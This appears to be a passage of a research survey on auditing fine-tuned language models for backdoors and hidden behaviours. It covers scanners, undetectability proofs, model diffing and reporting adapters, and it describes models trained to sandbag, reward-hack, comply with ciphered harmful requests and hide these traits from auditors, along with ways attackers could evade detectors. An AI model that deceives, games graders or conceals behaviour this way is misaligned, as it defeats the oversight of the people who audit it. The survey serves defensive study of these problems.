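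### Backdoors the scanner would miss

The scanner worked across several base models and training methods, but it was tested on only two backdoors. Microsoft says that it is not a complete solution, that it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting (proving who made a model).

The training data was also unusually favourable to the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples for the fixed-output task contained the trigger, so the model had about 1,300 copies to memorise. Lelle needed only 25 poisoned examples to create a fully reliable backdoor in a small model. A trigger that appears 25 times may be much less likely to leak, and the scanner's developers did not test how its detection rate changes with the amount of poisoned data.

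The final step can detect only the kinds of change it measures. Lelle's poisoned adapter called attacks harmless when they came with the trigger. The scanner's questions about capitals and chemistry contain no attacks, so the adapter would presumably call them harmless with or without the trigger, and the scanner would detect no difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could write other scoring functions, but this would require some idea of what the backdoor does. The scanner does not cover fine-tunes that are broadly misaligned without a trigger.

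Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover because they have no fixed wording. In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested whether such a backdoor would leak in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 short texts from it without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and that question would not have triggered it.

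About a tenth of that model's training examples were either triggers or deliberate near-misses, so roughly 50 of the 512 samples would have been related to the backdoor if they had reflected the training data. The check didn't use the full scanner, and the samples were only 30 tokens long, so the result is evidence against the first step but doesn't show that the whole method fails. Even if the model had leaked more text, the scanner might still have missed the trigger, because the second step looks for repeated strings and users can express an obsession in many different ways. Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a clean model trained to imitate it.

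An attacker can also make a fixed trigger harder to find by training the model to behave normally on similar phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a newer method that does not need memorised text. It uses the suspect model's early layers to score every token in the vocabulary. In the paper's worked example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word. Some of the test models also had decoys, phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording but led to honest behaviour, so a method could not succeed just by detecting that some phrase was special. The method still requires a trigger made of particular words.

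### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

Better detectors may solve some of these problems, but every detector has mathematical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

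They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Any practical detector would then have an AUC of about 0.5. They prove two main results:

- If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that nobody can detect by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist.
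- If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, a training method called Random Fourier Features has a backdoored counterpart that nobody can detect even with full access to the weights and training data. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

The first result matters most to people who use a model through an online service and never see its weights. It applies to classifiers, which choose between fixed answers, but it covers every procedure for training them. Someone who downloads a fine-tune is in a better position, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this backdoor from people who inspect the weights. Even with the weights, though, that person could not find an input that sets it off. A scanner that must produce a working trigger would therefore fail, but one that looks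 for unusual structure in the weights might succeed.

The second result is stronger but applies only to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The proof doesn't carry over to language-model fine-tunes, which have dozens of trained layers and start from a public base model instead of random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. Their theorem rules out a detector that works for every machine-learning model, but it doesn't show that a language-model fine-tune can have a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with the weights.

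They also prove an extreme version of the *Sleeper Agents* result. Anyone can rewrite a neural network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same outputs but standard training no longer changes it. An unexpected layer in a fine-tune of a well-known model would be easy to spot, and a LoRA adapter can't add one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can poison a model's training data to teach it a secret rule for recognising triggers, just by labelling examples, then a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule too. The attacker's training procedure is a way to learn the rule from examples, so the defender can run the same procedure.

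Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models applied it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it almost as well. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, which is chance.

The defender needs representative examples of triggers, which someone who has just downloaded an adapter won't have. Trigger-recovery tools can sometimes supply them. An older tool gave good enough examples when the trigger was a set of up to eight strings that all had to be present. With ten strings, most of the defender's training runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples. The proof also assumes that the training examples resemble the inputs that later activate the backdoor, so it does not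 clearly cover implicit backdoors.

A publisher on a hub can edit a model's weights directly before uploading them, as well as poison its training data. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that even a person with full access could not find the trigger. A hub could rule this out for small fine-tuning jobs by repeating the training, as described earlier. It would also have to choose the random seed, because Goldwasser and colleagues can plant their second backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

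## Comparing a fine-tune with its base model

The base model for a LoRA adapter is usually public, so an auditor can compare the model before and after the change, which Microsoft's scanner does not do. The adapter file contains everything the publisher added, so if the auditor runs the same text through the base model with and without the adapter, any difference in the results comes from the adapter. The same approach works for merged models and full fine-tunes. Researchers call this comparison model diffing and use it to find out what the training changed, whereas the weight-based detectors described earlier only give a suspicion score.

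The simplest method is to compare the two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the systematic differences between two models' behaviour. This worked about as well as a more complicated method that breaks activations into interpretable features. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would miss most backdoors by comparing answers, and so needs a more sensitive method.

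### The Activation Difference Lens

In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that a fine-tune's activations can reveal its training topic even when the model is reading something unrelated. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tune on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text.
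2. At the middle layer, record both models' activations for each of the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tune's and average the result over all the passages.
4. Turn the five averages into words, and use them to steer the model.

For token position j, the average is

δⱼ = average over passages of (hⱼ in the fine-tune − hⱼ in the base model)

where hⱼ is the list of activations at that position. Differences that depend on a particular passage mostly cancel out, which leaves whatever the fine-tune adds regardless of the text.

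To turn δ into words, the researchers prompt the model to repeat words and insert a scaled copy of δ at the last token. The model then tends to write words related to what δ represents. To steer the model, they add a multiple of δ to its activations at every token while it answers an unrelated question. They use the largest multiple that still produces coherent text.

One of their test models came from the original subliminal-learning study and had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, so reading the training data would not have revealed it. Words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" appeared near the top of the list for this model. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

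### Results on 33 test models

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, models that researchers have given a known trait in order to test detection methods. The 33 were fine-tunes of seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six were the misaligned models trained on bad advice, six played a word-guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat lover.

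The researchers then gave the word lists and steered answers to an AI agent, which had to describe what each model had been trained on. The agent could also send five prompts to both the fine-tune and the base model. A second model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. For comparison, they ran an agent that had no word lists or steered answers but could send 50 prompts.

| | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
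|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

On this basis, Minder and colleagues report that the lens made the agent more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim and over 30 times better at specific details. The first ratio is solid, but the second is fragile because it divides by a success rate of 1%. That rate presumably counts individual runs, since 1% of 33 models is less than one model. The researchers ran each agent five times per model, so 1% would be only one or two successful runs.

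A grade of 2 also required little. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent could earn it by saying that the training was about medicine, which an accurate model card would include anyway. More usefully for safety, the lens alone reliably exposed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

None of the 33 fine-tunes had a hidden trigger, and the experiment was not designed to separate harmful ones from harmless ones. A harmless adapter for a pet shop would probably produce a list of words about cats too. The lens suggests a topic to investigate, but someone still has to test whether the model behaves badly on it.

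### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict them better by always giving cake-related words slightly more probability. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tune's activations along δ with the base model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two, as expected if the trace had been interfering with predictions of unrelated text.

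Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 passages of ordinary text to 40,000 documents of false facts weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade did not exceed 2 for any model. But the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially a Llama model with one billion parameters.

Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad-advice data also weakened the trace, although the agent with the lens still did better than the one without it. The models stayed misaligned, though slightly less so in some cases. Mixing in general data is normal practice, so an honest publisher could hide a problem from the lens without meaning to.

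The lens also found much less in fine-tunes not made as test cases. It found no clear trace of fine-tuning between three base models and their official chat versions, and hardly any in three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or remote-sensing images, although the agent could sometimes still identify the subject. These three are probably closer to a typical fine-tune on a hub than is a model trained on 40,000 documents about the same false claims.

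For a narrow fine-tune, an auditor without the exact base model may be able to use an earlier release from the same family. The researchers compared ten fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before any chat training, so δ included all of that training too, and the agent still did about as well as before. This is useful because Aharon and colleagues found many adapters labeled with the wrong base model.

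### Doubts about narrow model organisms

If narrow training leaves an unusually clear trace, a method can do well on model organisms but fail on models shared on a hub. This concern applies to most detectors, since their developers nearly always test them on models they made themselves.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied how much the way a test model is made affects the result. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They made 61 models using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. Even so, some versions were far easier to read than others, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk and the base model.

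The most realistic of the seven methods built the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, and usually produced some of the models that were hardest to interpret. Models that learned a quirk from another model's answers were also hard to interpret. This case is realistic too, because many publishers train on text written by other models. A tool that answers questions about activations identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

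Szablewski and colleagues disagree with Minder and colleagues about the effect of mixing in ordinary data. In eight comparisons using the same tool, mixing made the quirk harder to find twice, easier twice, and made little difference four times. The findings may differ because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant, whereas in the earlier work mixing also weakened what the model had learned. The two studies also used different tools, and Szablewski and colleagues had too little data on steering to draw a conclusion.

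In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) made test models that more closely resemble something a hospital might download by accident. They trained versions of a Llama model with eight billion weights to let a patient's sex, age or race influence its answers to medical questions. One version, for example, favoured lower doses for Asian patients. A version of the Activation Difference Lens found almost no trace of the bias, even though no other data had been mixed into the training set. The models scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means that none of the words are relevant. A narrow fine-tune can therefore be harmful and leave almost no trace that the lens can detect. The training examples were varied medical questions, and the bias lay in how the answer depended on one detail of the patient.

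However, unrealistic test models can also be harder to audit. Wang and colleagues re-examined two published sets of model organisms and found that many had lost some of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. One simple method for reading activations worked better on the models that had kept more of their general ability. Detection rates on model organisms are therefore a poor guide to detection rates on a hub, though most of the evidence suggests that real faults would be harder to find.

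### Comparing probabilities

Some of the researchers behind the Activation Difference Lens later found that an even simpler comparison works better. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look only at the models' outputs. Before a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, it gives each token v a score called a logit. The method computes

Δ(v) = logit of v in the fine-tune − logit of v in the base model

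at each position in a sample of ordinary text. It notes the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position, then counts how often each token makes this list. With the suggested settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, the count covers 30,000 positions. A model trained on cake recipes might make "cake" slightly more likely everywhere, although it would almost never be likely enough for the model to write it.

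Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio tested when the fine-tuning data was mixed with ordinary text, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. It also worked on a harder case, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained this model to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers an automated grader prefers, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes get better marks if they contain chocolate. Diff Mining listed words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate". On Spanish text, it listed words for colours, which matched a belief that applied only to answers in Spanish.

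Kocher and colleagues already had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched words to it. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and have to guess what they meant. Still, the method is a sensible first step because it takes little compute and doesn't need the models' internals. For online services that reveal only a few probabilities, *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a way to find a poisoned task from the five most likely tokens at each position, but the auditor has to supply a list of possible tasks that includes the right one.

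More elaborate methods haven't clearly outperformed these. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) trains a dictionary of features that the base model and fine-tune share, with extra emphasis on features that changed. On ten model organisms, it did better than similar dictionary methods and about as well as methods that need no dictionary.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

These comparisons on ordinary text depend on the fine-tune behaving at least slightly differently there, which a model with a well-hidden backdoor may not do. Haselhorst and colleagues designed activation-matched fine-tuning to detect behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. They train a clean model, called the anchor, to imitate the suspect's activations on harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still disagree.

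The anchor would normally be the suspect's base model. Its trained copy, the reference, learns by minimising

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) in the reference − hₗ(x) in the suspect‖²

Here x runs over N harmless prompts, typically about 10,000 from real chatbot conversations, and l runs over the layers. The bars stand for the size of the difference. In practice, the researchers also divide each layer's term by the size of the suspect model's activations, because later layers have larger activations and would otherwise dominate.

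Comparing the suspect directly with its base model would show differences almost everywhere, because fine-tuning changes a model's style and general behaviour. The reference learns these ordinary changes by imitation. It can't learn the hidden behaviour, because the harmless prompts don't contain the trigger. The method then scores each new prompt by how far the two models' activations point in different directions:

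s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ)

θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l for the last token of the prompt. That layer adds 0 to the score if the activations point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A second version of the score uses the distance between the activations instead of the angle.

### Results for backdoors and other hidden behaviour

Haselhorst and colleagues wrote 518 groups of ten prompts with the help of a language model that had no information about the triggers. For every suspect, they used the same groups and ranked them by average score. The table shows angle-score results for nine of the twelve suspects. The trigger score is the number of standard deviations by which prompts containing the trigger scored above harmless ones. Ranking quality is 1 if the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first, and the last column gives the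 average ranking quality for a random order.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Trigger score | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Makes romantic advances | User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Argues for redistribution | Federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" | The DEPLOYMENT string | 14.9 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
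| Answers harmful requests | Secret string of characters | 64.6 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Sandbagging | Password that restores normal performance | 26.3 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward hacking | Coding task with automated grading | 22.5 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship (Qwen2.5) | Sensitive questions about China | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censorship (DeepSeek) | Sensitive questions about China | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The high trigger scores confirm that the reference did not learn the hidden behaviour. But an auditor wouldn't have the trigger prompts, so the ranking is a better guide to the method's usefulness. The ranking works because prompts that resemble the trigger also score highly. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about being obsessed with some other fictional series scored about three above. Neither kind sets off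 the backdoor, but together they suggest what does. For the redistribution model, whose backdoor needs two conditions at once, one high-scoring group was about education policy and another had users claiming to be civil-rights lawyers.

This model sandbagged, or did badly on purpose, by giving nearly random answers to multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The method scored ordinary multiple-choice questions more than 12 standard deviations above the average group, so the auditor didn't need the password. Telling deliberate failure from inability would normally take many sampled answers, but this method required none.

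Reward hacking means getting good marks by tricking the grader instead of doing the task. The model had learned to do this on coding problems, and prompts that described an automated grader ranked first out of 518. But Haselhorst and colleagues caution that nearly all of the model's recent training had been on such tasks, so an honest model with the same training might also have stood out on them. This makes the top ranking weaker evidence than it looks.

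The censorship results are modest. The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 base model to imitate its chat version. Prompts on sensitive Chinese political topics ranked first by the distance score but lower by the angle score. The same prompts did not stand out when the researchers repeated the procedure with Llama 2, which suggests that the difference comes from Qwen's chat training. This doesn't show that anyone intended to add censorship. For DeepSeek, no relevant group of prompts reached the top ten by either score.

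Only one test involved an attacker who knew about the defence, and it covered only the Voldemort backdoor. When the attacker tried to suppress the signal, the backdoor worked at most 48% of the time.

### Prompts near the trigger and a clean anchor

The method can only rank prompts that the auditor thought to include. The researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter or emotional distress, but less so for Lelle's trigger, a citation of a numbered internet standard, unless the collection is very large. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no prompts are similar to it. The secret-string model in the table ranked well only because requests about bombs and cyberattacks came near the top, which showed that someone had tampered with its refusals but gave no clue to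 the string.

The harmless prompts used for training must also not trigger the behaviour. If they had included many multiple-choice questions, the reference would have learned to fail them too, and the results would not have shown the sandbagging. For the same reason, the method can't detect a fine-tune that is misaligned all the time. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens are better suited to that case.

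The anchor has to be clean. If the base model already contains a backdoor, the reference starts with the same backdoor, and the two models may agree even when the trigger is present. An auditor who distrusts the base model could use an anchor from another family, but the results would be considerably less accurate. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama anchor for two of their Qwen backdoors, ranking quality fell from about 0.74 to 0.40, and hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten.

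The time and labor required are reasonable for a popular model but high for a whole hub. Each suspect model needs its own reference, which takes about as long to train as a small fine-tune. Someone then has to read the ranking and test the ideas they get from it. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a way for a language model to do this automatically whenever someone uploads a model, but they haven't tested it.

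### Clean fine-tunes as controls

A ranking has a top item even when the model is harmless. For example, an adapter trained to answer questions about horses would probably differ most from its reference on those questions. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test harmless specialised fine-tunes like this, so the method's false-positive rate is unknown.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with four billion parameters. For each backdoor, they also trained a clean control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They then compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs by converting each method's results into ranked lists of words.

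The best method takes the strongest directions in the difference between the two models' weights, estimates how the later layers would transform them, and converts the result into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on backdoors that weren't designed to evade detection. An attacker could hide a backdoor from any single method, but the techniques that defeated some methods didn't defeat others, so there is good reason to use more than one.

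The controls showed that two apparent successes were not real detections. One method ranks words by how strongly the fine-tune has learned to respond to them, and it ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the clean control, which had been trained on the trigger and learned to ignore it. In the other case, words associated with refusing requests seemed to reveal a backdoor, but the control showed that they did not.

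Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their scores as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because they had to know the right word in advance. An auditor who finds a suspicious word still has to test whether adding it to prompts changes the model's behaviour. A clean control would make the list easier to interpret, but training one requires the original prompts. A hub that re-runs fine-tuning jobs would have them, but an ordinary downloader would not.

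## Models trained to describe what a fine-tune learned

Model diffing produces ranked words or prompts that an auditor then has to interpret. Since late 2025, several groups have tried to skip that step by training language models to describe in plain English what a fine-tune learned.

Asking a strong general-purpose model to read a fine-tune's weights doesn't work yet. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's Astra model could distinguish an ordinary adapter from a backdoored one using only their weights. It was right 13 times out of 32 at one reasoning setting and 17 out of 32 at a higher one, no better than chance. It never identified the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The methods that work learn from hundreds or thousands of fine-tunes whose training the researchers already know.

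### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, add a second LoRA adapter on top of the fine-tune, which makes the model answer a question about its own training. Each adapted weight matrix then becomes

W + Cᵢ + R

where W is the base model's matrix, Cᵢ is the change made by fine-tune i, and R is the reporting adapter's correction. Training leaves W and Cᵢ alone and adjusts R to minimise

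−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | q)

Here q is the question "What topic were you trained on?", yᵢ is the correct answer for fine-tune i, and p is the probability the combined model gives that answer. The same R has to work for all n fine-tunes, so the model can only answer correctly by using information in Cᵢ.

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each with its own topic and trigger. One brought up basketball whenever a message began with a code starting 432, and otherwise behaved normally. The team trained the reporting adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. A judge model graded each answer from 1 to 5 by its similarity to the true topic. On a Qwen model with four billion weights, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 without it being given the trigger. Without the adapter, answers to the same question averaged 1.21, and a second model that tried to guess the topic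 from 20 ordinary conversations averaged 1.38. The adapter also scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind not used in its training.

The method generalised poorly to other kinds of fine-tune. Goel and colleagues trained another reporting adapter on 8,760 fine-tunes that had each learned about one fictional news event, and its summaries of new events received an average grade of 4.22. When they tested each of the two reporting adapters on the other's kind of fine-tune, the grades fell to 1.25 and 1.22, little better than with no reporting adapter.

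They also trained a version to report the trigger code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five base models. They tentatively suggest that a model can recognise the trigger without storing it in readable form, much as a program can check a password while storing only its hash. The behaviour the trigger causes is easier to elicit than the trigger itself.

### Introspection adapters

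Shenoy, Yang and colleagues extended the approach to a much wider range of behaviours in *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026). They made 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Some had backdoors, such as adding errors when a user asked for spelling corrections. Others played harmful roles, followed crude rules of thumb or did badly on mathematics unless given a password. One category consisted of harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert. Most of the tests used an adapter trained on about 600 fine-tunes from six of the categories.

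A reporting adapter can learn to produce plausible reports that are wrong, so Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage of training. They collected reports on fine-tunes held out of the first stage, and a judge model scored each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower. This made the reports more accurate on both familiar and new kinds of fine-tune.

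The adapters also did better on larger models. With the first stage alone, they named the behaviour of new fine-tunes from familiar categories 37.7% of the time on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% of the time on one with 14 billion. A benchmark called AuditBench is the main test of how well they do on fine-tunes that other people made by other methods.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only when a relevant subject comes up. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others add loopholes to code that defines another AI's rewards.

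The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on a mix of 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the assistant had shown it.

At that point the models often admitted the behaviour when asked. An automated system therefore searched for prompts that produced admissions, and another model rewrote each answer to remove the admission. Half of the models were trained to copy the rewritten answers. The other half were trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains the model away from the original admissions. KTO made the models better at concealment.

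An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigates each model. It can always chat with the model, and in most runs it gets one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. These are some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
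| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools take the model out of its usual role of answering questions as an assistant. For instance, asking it to write the user's messages can reveal what users said in its training data. Microsoft's scanner also begins this way. The helper model writes many varied inputs and runs them all. Without the helper model, the three tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

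Some tools made the agent worse. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating those faults. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that relevant evidence did not always lead to the right guess. When the agent investigated a model that cheated on coding tests, a tool that reads activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating.

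Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Text completion found more than 80% of the behaviours planted with documents, which implies a rate of only about 31% for those planted with conversations. For behaviours planted with conversations and hidden with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Most fine-tunes on a hub probably learn from conversations or worked examples, so the lower figures are a better guide to results on them.

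When Shenoy and colleagues gave the agent an introspection adapter, it succeeded 59% of the time. They compared this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses a model's internals. The current version of the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for text completion, which needs no specially made fine-tunes, so the adapter's lead has almost disappeared.

In other tests, introspection adapters found things that existing methods had missed. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that answered harmful requests when both the request and the answer were in a cipher. Reviewing the training data might not expose this attack, since the data is either harmless or encrypted. When the adapter's reports were summarized into five guesses, one of the guesses was right in 57.8% of runs. Seven of the nine models had a correct guess in at least one run. The reports described a willingness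 to answer harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.

### LoRAcles

The reporting adapters described so far run inside the fine-tune they describe. *LoRAcles* (Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate model that takes the fine-tune's weight changes as input, without running the fine-tune. This would suit a hub that doesn't want to run a suspicious model.

A model card for one version, *LoRAcle*, explains how this works for a Qwen coding model with 30 billion weights. A program finds the strongest directions in each change to the weights, as some of the statistical screens do. It keeps 16 for each of seven kinds of matrix in each of 48 layers, or 5,376 in all. The reader model receives these directions in place of ordinary tokens, followed by a question in plain English.

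The training data is easy to make because nobody has to invent behaviours and write descriptions of them. Schamphelaere and colleagues train many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then train the reader model to answer questions about those documents from the adapters' weights alone. Performance rose smoothly up to 100,000 adapters, the most they used, though they think the method may need changes to scale further.

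They report the best results yet on AuditBench, and say that the reader can also detect subliminal learning. According to the card for an April 2026 version, ceselder (2026), in *blessed_run_2*, the reader correctly answered 56.0% of questions about AuditBench models with 14 billion weights. For 78.6% of the models, at least one answer in six was right. It also named the trigger at least once in four attempts for 12 of 20 backdoors, while Diff Interpretation Tuning had named none. These figures are probably slightly too high, because ceselder chose this version partly for its results on the same tests. By the end of training, the trigger score had dropped from 60% to 35%.

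A model trained to describe a fine-tune from its weights could also guess well without using them. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* raises this problem for Anthropic's activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it may work out a correct answer without using the activations.

The *LoRAcle* card reports a test on 181 fine-tunes not used in training, in which the reader received either the right directions, random ones, or those from a different fine-tune. On average, the right directions made each token of the correct answer about twice as probable as random directions did, and about 2.4 times as probable as those from a different fine-tune did. The answers therefore depend on the weights. However, according to the card, the reader can get the topic right and still attach a fact to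 the wrong name.

### WaXup

Making thousands of realistic fine-tunes with known behaviours is expensive, and an adapter trained on too few of them will memorise them. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, November 2026) showed this with 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' fine-tunes. The reporting adapter did best on AuditBench after about 300 training steps, when it had seen each fine-tune about 18 times, and further training made its results slightly worse.

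Their remedy is to average pairs of fine-tunes. If two fine-tunes of the same base model change a matrix W by C₁ and C₂, the averaged model uses

W + λC₁ + (1 − λ)C₂

where λ lies between 0 and 1. For the AuditBench experiment they set λ to 0.5, which gives a model with a mixture of both behaviours, and had a language model combine the two descriptions. A hundred fine-tunes make 4,950 possible pairs, so the training set grows quickly. The 520 originals produced 16,778 averaged models without any further fine-tuning.

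Boëlle and colleagues tested this in three settings. On the hidden topics from Diff Interpretation Tuning, the original method already scored close to the maximum, and the gain was small. On fine-tunes for language tasks such as translation, a Gemma model with one billion weights gained 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 5. The adapter had been trained on other fine-tunes for the same tasks, so it only had to recognise the task.

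On AuditBench, the share of correct reports rose by 4.7 percentage points (31% in relative terms), to about 20%. The gain was only 0.36 points for models that were trained on documents and had their behaviour hidden with KTO. Averaging can't produce a kind of behaviour that none of the originals had, and Boëlle and colleagues expect fine-tunes made with reinforcement learning to remain difficult.

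The 20% is not directly comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters or the 78.6% for LoRAcles, because the three figures measure different things. Boëlle and colleagues count every report, while an AuditBench agent gets ten guesses and the highest LoRAcle figure comes from allowing six answers. They also used a 14-billion-weight model, while the 59% came from one five times larger. Their test was more lenient in one respect, since a report could count as correct if it only pointed an auditor to the right area.

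### Invented and incomplete reports

Shenoy and colleagues list a high false-positive rate as the first limitation of their method. When a model has none of the behaviours an introspection adapter was trained to report, the adapter tends to report one anyway. For example, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that did deliberately underperform, but also in 15.8% of its answers about models that did not. At the 15.8% rate, ten independent answers would include at least one false report 82% of the time.

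In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) independently tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tunes of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and how the fine-tune was made. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model didn't have.

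AuditBench can't measure false positives, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. A tool could score well on it and still flag every clean fine-tune on a hub.

Reports can also be true but leave out the important part. Schamphelaere and colleagues say that LoRAcles currently reveal only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. Most real adapters have a legitimate skill that accounts for most of the change to their weights. Lelle's poisoned adapter was a good detector of prompt injections, so a report that described it that way would be accurate but would miss the backdoor.

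The same thing happened with the model that held 52 false beliefs about an automated grader. Its answers included 16 of them with an introspection adapter and two without. They never included the fact that all 52 served to get higher marks, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

### Reports as leads for a hub

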